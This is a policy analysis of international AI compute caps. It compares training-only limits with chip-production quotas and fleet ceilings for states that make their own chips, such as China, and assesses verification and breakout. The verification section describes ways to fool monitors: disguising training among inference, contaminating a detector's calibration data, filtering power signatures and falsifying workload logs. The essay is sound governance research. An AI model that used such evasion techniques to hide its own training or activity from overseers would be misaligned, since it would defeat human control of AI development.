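# Limiting AI chip production or only AI training in states that make their own chips

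## What a compute cap can limit, and why home-made chips matter

A compute cap is a limit, agreed between states, on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Researchers propose such caps to slow or stop the development of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The most capable systems today need thousands of expensive, specialized processors, called AI chips or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. The proposal relies on this, because inspectors can count processors. A cap can restrict what a state does with its AI chips, how many it makes, or how many it holds. The choice matters most for China, because it makes its own AI chips.

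Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that bans large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, and restricts nothing else. China complies, and inspectors find no forbidden runs. Meanwhile, its factories keep making AI chips, and its companies install them in data centers where existing models answer questions and write code for customers, all of which the treaty allows. After five years, China has several times as many chips as when it signed. If it then leaves the treaty, it can train a forbidden model much sooner than it could have on the day it signed, and the same is true of the United States.

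Gan (2026) builds an economic model of this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leading and a following country both pause, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, even though neither side had broken a rule in the meantime. The follower would by then have sixteen times the computing power, but the time falls only by about half, partly because Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of the computing power behind it. The numbers are illustrative and the doubling rate is an assumption, but the direction of the effect is more robust, since any growth in the stock of computing power shortens the time.

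No such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and says they depend on tools, such as meters built into the chips, that do not yet work well enough to support a treaty. The proposals come from researchers, and one full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing. Several other works on the subject also come from MIRI, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it might seem.

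### Training, inference, and chips that do both

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model on new input, applying what it learned in training (Nvidia, *What’s the Difference Between Deep Learning Training and Inference?*). According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Inference fleets grow large because companies run many copies at once to serve many customers.

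The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and one H100 performs 989 trillion per second in the 16-bit format common in AI work. Scher and colleagues use that speed as a unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up different kinds of chips. The unit leaves out differences in memory, which they judge to matter less than raw speed. They calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which their draft bans training. 16,000 H100s would need less than a day if they worked together as efficiently as 16 do, so the size of a lawful chip fleet matters even under a treaty that restricts only training.

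Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification points out, so a state that claims to use its chips only for inference has to show that the claim is true. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* gives an example of chips switching from training to inference: the processors that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is contracting for at a data center called Colossus 1 were originally used for training. A breakaway state would have to make the opposite switch. The wiring between its chips may make that difficult, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, as Scher and colleagues note.

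Some firms now sell chips specialized for inference. The head of one of them, Rebellions, says in TechRadar's *‘Those two jobs need different physics’* that training and inference hardware are starting to diverge. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but treaty designers would welcome the trend if it held. MIRI cautions that a determined state might still train large models on chips such as Groq's, though they would probably do it badly, if at all. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to make training impossible, which is a stricter requirement than being poor at it.

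### Use, production and holdings

The computing power a state can use for training depends on how many chips it has and how much of their time goes to training. Its stock of chips next year will be its current stock, plus the chips it makes and imports, minus those it exports or scraps and those that wear out. A cap on production limits how many chips the state can add by making them, while a cap on training limits how much it can use its chips for that purpose.

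A training cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP but does not limit the number of chips. In the version Barnett describes, states gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, check that nobody uses them for a forbidden run, and track newly made chips so that they go only to monitored sites. Inference on existing models remains legal. Checking what chips are doing (chip-use verification) can involve on-site inspectors, readings of power and network traffic, and re-running a sample of the operator's declared work.

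A production quota restricts how many AI chips, or how much computing capacity, a state may make in a year. It slows the growth of the state's chip stock but doesn't limit the chips the state already has. Because chips wear out or become outdated, the stock eventually stops growing under a constant quota. A state that made one million H100-equivalents a year, imported none, and retired each after four years would end up with about four million. A quota on the number of chips would be looser than one on capacity, since each new generation of chips is more powerful. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the governing council may limit yearly production to replacing aging chips and expanding modestly, so that no member stockpiles chips.

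Few other proposals would cap chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that two include production caps, while six would track production without necessarily limiting it.

A fleet ceiling limits the total computing capacity that a state may hold at one time. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists a maximum number of chips per "entity" and a maximum training run size as separate options for a pause. If "entity" meant a company, a country could get around the ceiling by having more companies, so a ceiling between states has to count all the computing capacity in each country. A ceiling also lets states keep their chip factories, so a state at its ceiling might still have enough manufacturing capacity to double its fleet within a year or two of leaving the agreement. A tight production quota would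 have discouraged it from building that capacity.

A factory declaration is a state's report, open to inspection, of what each of its chip factories, memory plants and packaging plants makes. It limits nothing itself, but it makes the other limits checkable. Without declarations, other states would have to trust that a quota was being kept, and enforcing a ceiling would depend on finding every hidden data center. Even a pure training cap needs some account of new chips, because monitors can watch only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip enters the monitored system as it leaves the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. They also expect that search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks, since a small data center looks much like any other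 building.

A declaration would have to cover the steps by which AI chips are made. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of the main processor, the logic chip, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only a share of the chips on each wafer work (the yield), so inspectors cannot calculate the number of working chips from the number of wafers alone. Separate plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that most advanced AI chips need to keep the processor supplied with data. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side in one unit. Technicians test the parts and the finished unit. Assemblers build the units that pass into servers, with networking and cooling, and the servers go to a data center. A shortage at any step limits total output, and inspectors can compare the counts from different steps. Outside China, few firms carry out these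 steps. Koopmanschap and Barten name three that make HBM, one (TSMC of Taiwan) that makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and one (ASML of the Netherlands) that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines for printing their circuits.

### Breakout, in secret or in the open

In arms control, breakout means leaving or openly breaking an agreement to build what it forbids before others can stop it. Breakout time is how long that takes, measured here from the decision to the finished model. The post *AI breakout time* takes the concept from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from a bomb. It recommends two to three years for AI, because estimates are so uncertain that an estimated three years might turn out to be one.

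It also points out that breakout time depends on the strength of the permitted model as well as the number of chips. A pause that permits a stronger model and N chips may leave about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and 2N chips. This is a conjecture unsupported by any calculation, but it shows why limits on chips and models can partly substitute for each other.

A state's breakout reserve is the chips it lawfully holds and could use for a breakout. In the imagined treaty between Washington and Beijing, China's reserve is every chip in its inference fleet that can be used for training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that if states scrapped their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They would still let the chips run, because existing AI is useful and because they are optimistic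 that monitoring, backed by a will to enforce, would be enough.

Monitoring deals with covert violations, such as a training run disguised as customer traffic or a data center that isn't on any register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. States may refuse to sign an agreement without them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each side can tell if the other is complying.

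A violation does not need to be detected if the government commits it openly, by sending the inspectors home or giving formal notice that it is leaving, and then starting to train. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. Against overt violations, they rely on denying chips and equipment, mainly to states outside the agreement, and on enforcement, which begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the violator's project. Their draft also allows for chips that the governing council could disable remotely. But the council takes its active decisions by consensus and China has a seat on it, so as the text stands the council could not disable China's chips unless China agreed.

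A member might even be able to leave the agreement legally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons and on the environment. It recommends that an AI agreement let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and assumes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Finke suggests a notice period of four months, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. One reason is that the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date took about four months, and members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is building one. A member that had already installed years' worth of inference chips would not need to build a data center, and its rivals would have four months to respond.

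### Why a state with its own fabs is a different case

If a country buys all its AI chips, the sellers keep leverage over it even after it breaks out of the treaty, because they can stop deliveries that same day. The effect is not immediate, since the chips it already has will keep working, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile beforehand. But the country's stock of chips stops growing and then begins to shrink, because chips last only a few years. Sellers who track their deliveries also know roughly how large the reserve is.

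A country with its own fabs, memory plants and packaging plants loses only its imports if it leaves the agreement. It can keep adding chips, and can switch production from phone or car chips to AI chips if its factories allow it. Controls on chip sales do not affect that output. Controls on machinery can slow its growth, because some of the machines are very hard to replace. *AI breakout time* puts ASML's sales of extreme ultraviolet machines at about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Machinery controls have much less effect on machines that are already running.

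Scher and colleagues build this difference into their draft. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, but each sale of the equipment that makes AI chips needs the consent of the whole council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. They reason that a chip affects the balance for a few years, while a factory can go on adding chips for many. They worry most that a country will join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leave. China would join with a chip industry already in place. The rule on equipment covers sales within a country as well as between countries, so it would apply to new machines from Chinese suppliers, but not to the machines that Chinese fabs already own.

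## The case for limiting only training

The fullest argument for restricting how states use AI chips without limiting how many they have accompanies the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. The treaty would require states to limit training, track new AI chips, and restrict research into better training methods and better chips, but its limit on chip production is optional. A member could keep its chips, make more, and run existing models on them as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model.

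### What the draft forbids

Under Article IV, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need permission. They have to show the treaty's technical staff their code, data and an estimate of the FLOP they will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about a week, anyone may train without permission. The technical staff could grant exceptions for uses they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

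A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't realistically stop people from running them. The purpose of the lower limit is to stop people from improving them very much, which a treaty can do.

The main ban would immediately prohibit training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows. The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit FLOP instead and set the cap low to leave room for error. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped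 ships they already had, as a precedent for a cap below current levels.

A fixed cap on training FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve. By the estimate used in the paper, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. This is why the draft restricts research as well as training, which is a burdensome addition to a proposal whose appeal is that it leaves most uses of AI alone.

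Article V would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a site that its government has declared and opened to monitoring. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them, or work together on a job. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical staff's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the staff certified its destruction, so that nobody could write off chips and then repair them elsewhere. Owners would keep their property, and large data centers could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely.

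The line at 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the line by accident, but a line so low is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

### Why leave the chips running

A treaty that removed AI chips would take away services that people rely on now. Scher and colleagues see two ways to prevent large training runs: ensuring that nobody has the hardware, or ensuring that nobody uses it for those runs. If monitoring works, the second way prevents the same runs with much less disruption, because companies can keep running the models they have.

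This holds only while existing models are safe to run. The authors judged in August 2025 that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, much closer. They write that states would also have to control inference if someone had already trained a model that could do a substantial part of AI research. That is much harder, because inspectors would have to establish what the model was working on as well as confirm that nobody was training it. The authors' judgment about existing models is more than a year old, and every stronger model released before a treaty takes effect makes it less reliable.

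Letting members make and hold chips under supervision also gives states a reason to join. States outside the agreement would find it hard to buy chips or the machines that make them, and could face sabotage or attack if they tried to build a forbidden model. A country that imports all its chips would therefore have a strong reason to join. China makes its own, so it would gain less from access to foreign supply and more from the assurance that other members would not sabotage or attack its fabs and data centers as long as it complied.

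The paper accepts that scrapping the chips would lengthen breakout time, but questions whether the gain justifies shutting off every AI chip. That is a reasonable objection to an extreme option, but it is weak against milder ones such as a production quota or a fleet ceiling. A state could stop adding chips and still run those it has, which would preserve nearly all of today's services.

### Checking what the chips are doing

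The case depends on chip-use verification, which Article VII would make continuous at every declared site. Scher and Thiergart describe the general method as a kind of bookkeeping. Inspectors know how many chips a site has, so they know how many chip-hours are available. The operator declares how it used them, and the inspectors check the declarations by whatever means they have. The site passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

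The number of hours that inspectors can leave unaccounted for depends on the size of the site. By the figures in the treaty draft, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. To rule out a run of that size over a month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's running time. At a site ten times larger, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent. This is a difficulty for a proposal that doesn't limit the number of chips, because inspectors need greater accuracy as that number rises.

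**Inspectors and cameras.** Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, look at the cabling and notice signs of tampering. They can't tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or running one. Governments could start inspections almost immediately, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. The American nuclear safety regulator sets a precedent by keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. Cameras that reveal tampering would cover the hours when inspectors are away, and show chips leaving the building or technicians rewiring them.

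Foreign officials would be more or less permanently inside buildings that hold valuable models and customers' data, which would put secrets at risk. Military and intelligence agencies would object most, and the draft allows them more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That may be the only way to get their agreement, but it means physical inspection would be lightest at the sites where a government could most easily hide something.

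A chip's electricity use changes with the work it does, and a sensor can record this without reading any code or data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. He attached a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a small model and trained one. He then fitted a detector to only the permitted work, so it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

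Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and were worse at catching disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy from measurements of electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari 98 percent from the chips' own readings. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's study, and to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's, against diluted forms of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 percent with a second test that looks for each update to the model's parameters.

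The new method has its own weakness. Inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's chips, and if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the detector can learn to ignore training. In one trial, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed one form of hidden training completely. A simple test of the equipment would not have revealed the problem, because the detector gave no false alarms and still caught undisguised training.

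The detector would also be harder to use at scale. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a large training run should set off thousands of sensors together, so inspectors could probably disregard isolated alarms. But a test on one chip running a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, can't show whether that would work. Kimpson also did not test Huawei's Ascend chips, or an operator who adapts the disguise to evade the detector.

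A cheaper option is to measure the power draw of the whole building, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models mathematically. Training repeats the same step, roughly once a second in the model, so the site's power draw has a regular pulse that inference lacks. An operator who can filter out the frequencies around the pulse can remove it without changing the rest of the signal.

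**Network traffic.** A device on the cables could copy the data that passes between chips, and inspectors could look for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. This gives much more detail than power readings, but it also captures the operator's secrets, so both governments would have to vet the device and store its recordings where neither could freely read them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think such taps could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, with taps only on the link between a data center and the outside world. The design is schematic and still has to be built and tested. The draft would also let inspectors slow the links between chips to make training impractical.

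Logs of what each chip did are easy to require but also easy to falsify. Inspectors would test them by re-running a sample of the logged jobs on other computers and comparing the results. An operator who had trained a model but logged the time as customer traffic would have to produce fake traffic that passed this test.

Re-running could provide strong evidence, but it is far from ready. Inference does not always give exactly the same output twice, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless variation from fraud. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run. Re-running puts secrets at greater risk than any other method here, because the inspectors' computers need the operator's actual model, code and data. Neither the United States nor China would send those to a machine that the other controlled.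 *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running the checks in a data center that both sides have verified, without exposing the model, code or data. Only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include re-running.

**On-chip mechanisms.** The chip could keep a cryptographically signed record of its work. Some processors already have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. In principle this reveals the least, since inspectors would receive a proof instead of the data. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that only one vendor offers even part of this for AI inference, but estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if required to use it.

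Protecting against a rival government is harder than protecting against ordinary hackers. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five more years. Domestically made chips add a problem that more engineering may not solve. If Huawei designs the security feature and a Chinese fab makes it, American inspectors would have to make sure it contains no back door, and Chinese inspectors would have to do the same for Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this method, and say that states may need to replace insecure chips. A separate secure processor, fitted beside an existing chip to monitor it, might avoid this problem. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

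If the technical staff can't get enough assurance about a site, Article VII requires the operator to turn its chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is the most dependable check, since it works today and exposes no secrets, but it loses the value that the training-only approach is meant to preserve. Existing services can continue only where the other methods give enough assurance.

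Evidence can also come from people. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, which need little preparation. They can't say how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The treaty draft offers asylum to informants and their families. It also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. Each inspection needs the consent of the whole governing council, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory.

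Assessments of whether a training limit could be verified vary with how much access they assume. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data center computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. It deliberately assumes hard conditions, including training spread across many small sites and states that insist on secrecy for their most sensitive work. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. These views are compatible. A training cap signed in 2026 might be checkable if both governments let foreign inspectors live in their data centers, but one that properly protected their secrets would probably have to wait until the 2030s.

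### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues compare their approach to nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. A country under safeguards may own reactors and even uranium enrichment plants, which can also produce material for a bomb, but it has to declare them and let the agency verify that no nuclear material goes missing. A training cap would treat AI chips in much the same way.

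Nuclear safeguards show that states will accept intrusive monitoring of a valuable industry for decades. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. Safeguards are weaker evidence that China and the United States would accept the same, because both have nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of countries that don't.

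Inspecting training also differs physically from inspecting uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, but they can't seal a chip that is in commercial use. A chip used for training also looks the same afterward as one used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors have to monitor chip use as it happens or reconstruct it from records.

The history also gives some support to limits on capacity. North Korea withdrew from the treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The governments that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran wanted time to respond if it broke its promises, so in addition to better inspections, they limited how many centrifuges it could use to enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could hold. Safeguards alone would have alerted them to an attempt to build a bomb without giving them that time.

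### Detecting a breakout is not the same as delaying it

The same objection applies to a training cap. With better monitoring, other states learn sooner that China has begun a forbidden run, but early detection is of little use if they cannot respond. Monitoring does not slow the run or offset the inference chips that China has added since it signed.

Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring also makes the chips easier to disable. Under Article V, a state's large clusters would be at a limited number of declared sites, and its rivals would know where the sites were and what they held. Other states could watch the sites continuously and disable them if necessary. Training a large model takes time, so an attacker would only have to interrupt it. A government that expected this might decide that breaking out wasn't worth trying.

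China has a veto on the council, but Article XII of the draft lets any member with credible evidence of a serious violation act on its own, and the council reviews the action afterwards. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the member may use cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data center. The other members, including on paper the country under attack, promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

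This threat is hard to believe between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The examples cited are the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China could, as could the United States if China were enforcing the treaty. A president who learned of a forbidden training run near Shanghai would have to weigh a danger that many advisers might dispute against a risk of war that all of them would accept was real. A cyberattack is easier to imagine, but a government planning a breakout would prepare for one.

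Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that shutdown would remain a reliable last resort, because once the chips are in one place, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. That works against a company that breaks the rules, but the operator can't be relied on to cut the power in a breakout by the state, because it takes its orders from the government that is breaking out.

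The withdrawal clause has a similar problem. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If a departing state obeyed, it would leave with almost no breakout reserve. But a state leaving to train a forbidden model would have no reason to obey, though its refusal would make its intentions clear.

It would be better to build ways of disabling the chips into the chips or their sites beforehand. Scher and colleagues mention several such measures but leave them out of the draft, which is limited to minimal deterrence. The United States and China could install killswitches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or states could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them. Any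 of these measures would shrink the usable breakout reserve without reducing the number of chips that serve customers.

They would also give a rival power over a large part of the economy. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. But if China is one of those parties, it regains its veto. Otherwise, it has to trust the US government not to shut down its data centers during an unrelated dispute.

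Domestic chip production complicates this further. China would have to put the locks into its own processors and let foreign experts confirm that they worked, both at the design stage and in the factory. Even then, a killswitch would disable only the chips that had one. After a breakout, Chinese fabs could make new chips without it, unless someone disabled the fabs as well.

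## The case for limiting chip production

A production quota would slow the growth of a state's breakout reserve. It would work even if inspectors couldn't tell what each chip was doing, and it wouldn't depend on anyone being willing to attack a data center.

### The quota in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the council the power to limit chip production (Article VI, paragraph 7). The stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of capacity that would allow rapid breakout. But the power covers only output, so a state could obey the limit while building fabs and leaving them half idle. The paragraph also includes no figure for the limit and no rule for dividing the total among members. The United States and China would each want the larger share and would have to negotiate the split.

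The United States and China would also have to agree to have a quota at all. They are the council's only initial members and each has a veto, so either could block a quota, as Washington could do if it wanted to protect Nvidia's sales. Without an agreement, production would have no limit. By contrast, the draft requires plants that inspectors can't track to stop making AI chips until tracking works. The head of the technical staff can tighten the training limits for 30 days without waiting for the council, but has no such power over production.

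If the treaty itself set the quota and the council could raise it only by consensus, either country could use its veto to keep the quota in place, but not to block it from being set. The two governments would then have to agree on the number before signing, which would make the treaty harder to conclude.

### Other proposals

The only other production cap in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Under this proposal, governments would give each chipmaker a quota and require a license for production above a set level. They could adjust the quotas as demand, risks and stockpiles changed. One model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on estimates of legitimate need. Another is the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933,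 under which the US government paid farmers to grow less. Chipmakers might likewise receive compensation.

This quota is meant to slow AI development and give regulators time, and the argument for it has little to do with breakout. The paper's examples of who would set quotas are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them. The penalties include cutting off a chipmaker's access to lithography machines, design software and rare earths. They would seriously threaten TSMC but would be a weaker threat to Chinese fabs, because those fabs already can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and China is the main producer of rare earths. If only the five named producers adopted quotas, they would give up part of their lead over China while Chinese output continued to grow.

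Other plans restrict chips without limiting how many a producer makes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states outside its safeguards. A country with its own fabs could still supply itself. PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier training, suggests inspecting chip factories and considering limits on how powerful chips may become.

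### Why not let the chips accumulate?

Another argument for limiting chip production comes from a critique of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, discusses the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but let computing power keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. AI systems could then take over improving AI software, with each improvement speeding up the next, and they would have far more chips to do it with.

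In the plan's own figures, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes this feedback process about five times faster. The process would therefore run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than it would have at the start, and about 600 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2040. If research speeds up with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the 2033 figure would be ten. Either speedup would leave other governments much less time to respond.

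Forethought's alternative is to ban building more computing capacity and fabs, and let software improve slowly. The main reason is that lifting a cap is easier than removing a large stock of chips. Governments can let factories expand if a cap proves unnecessary, though this takes time. But if they find they have allowed too many chips, they have to persuade the owners to scrap valuable property.

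Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. More computing power would let developers build large AI systems whose written reasoning people can read, while software progress might produce smaller systems whose reasoning people can't read. Software also leaks to other countries more easily than hardware. But both points only weakly support a training cap with unrestricted chip production, because the cap would stop developers from training the large new models. Developers would mainly use the extra chips to serve more customers.

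The post *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no case in which a pause led to a burst of progress because the means of progress had kept improving in the meantime. A training cap might be an exception, because chipmakers would still have a large market. Companies would keep buying chips for inference, and every purchase would add to the reserve of chips that could be used for training if the cap ended.

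### What a quota should count

A treaty could limit wafers, processors, memory stacks, finished chips or total computing capacity. Wafers are a poor choice because yield varies. A wafer with room for 60 large processors gives 24 working ones at a yield of 40 percent and 48 at 80 percent, so a fab could double its output within the quota by improving its process. Counting working processors (dies) avoids this problem, but some AI chips join two dies in one package, so negotiators would have to specify whether the quota counts dies or packages. A limit on memory stacks would mostly affect AI chips, since high-bandwidth memory has few other large uses. But stacks differ in size and speed, and a chipmaker short of them could put fewer on each chip.

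A more serious flaw in a quota on finished chips is that it doesn't limit their speed. Suppose a state starts with no chips, makes 750,000 a year, and retires each after five years. Its fleet levels off at 3.75 million chips, or five years of output. If every chip is as fast as an H100, the fleet's computing capacity levels off too. But if each year's chips are twice as fast as the previous year's, capacity keeps doubling.

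| Year | Chips in service (millions) | Capacity if chip speed stays the same (million H100-equivalents) | Capacity if speed doubles each year (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 23.25 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 46.50 |

In the fifth year, the five generations of chips have relative speeds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31. Five generations of unchanged chips would add up to 5, so the state has about six times the capacity the quota seems to allow. Chips usually improve more slowly. If they improved by 40 percent a year, the state would have 2.2 times that capacity in year five, and the multiple would keep rising.

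A quota therefore has to count computing capacity. Scher and colleagues' draft has a suitable measure, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,824 trillion for 16-bit operations. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, but each number has half as many bits, so the score is nearly the same. This means a manufacturer can't make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed in a different format. The draft also uses a separate limit on memory to define which clusters need monitoring, and a quota could add one too.

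The measure should also reflect what the chip could do with every restriction removed. Intel already sells Xeon processors with features that customers can later switch on with a firmware update, as Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. If a quota counted only a chip's speed when it left the factory, a chipmaker could ship processors locked at half speed, and the government could unlock them on the day it left the treaty.

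The draft's ban on research into better chips would reduce the problem if states complied with it. The ban would be hardest to enforce in a state whose chips lag behind the best foreign ones, because that state could improve its chips by copying existing designs.

The quota would not cover consumer devices. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay defending Plan A, reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. If output seemed likely to roughly double, the plan's writers would consider tradable production permits for consumer hardware, or chips redesigned so they can't train AI. A government couldn't secretly use so many devices that belong to other people, so closing this loophole is probably not urgent.

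### Replacing worn-out chips

A quota meant only to replace worn-out chips has to be based on the size of the existing fleet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If chips last five years, replacing a fleet of that size takes 224,000 chips a year. A quota of 750,000 a year would let the fleet more than triple, so the number chosen determines whether a quota freezes the breakout reserve or only slows its growth. Negotiators might be tempted to set the quota at China's actual output when they sign, which may differ from the number needed for replacement.

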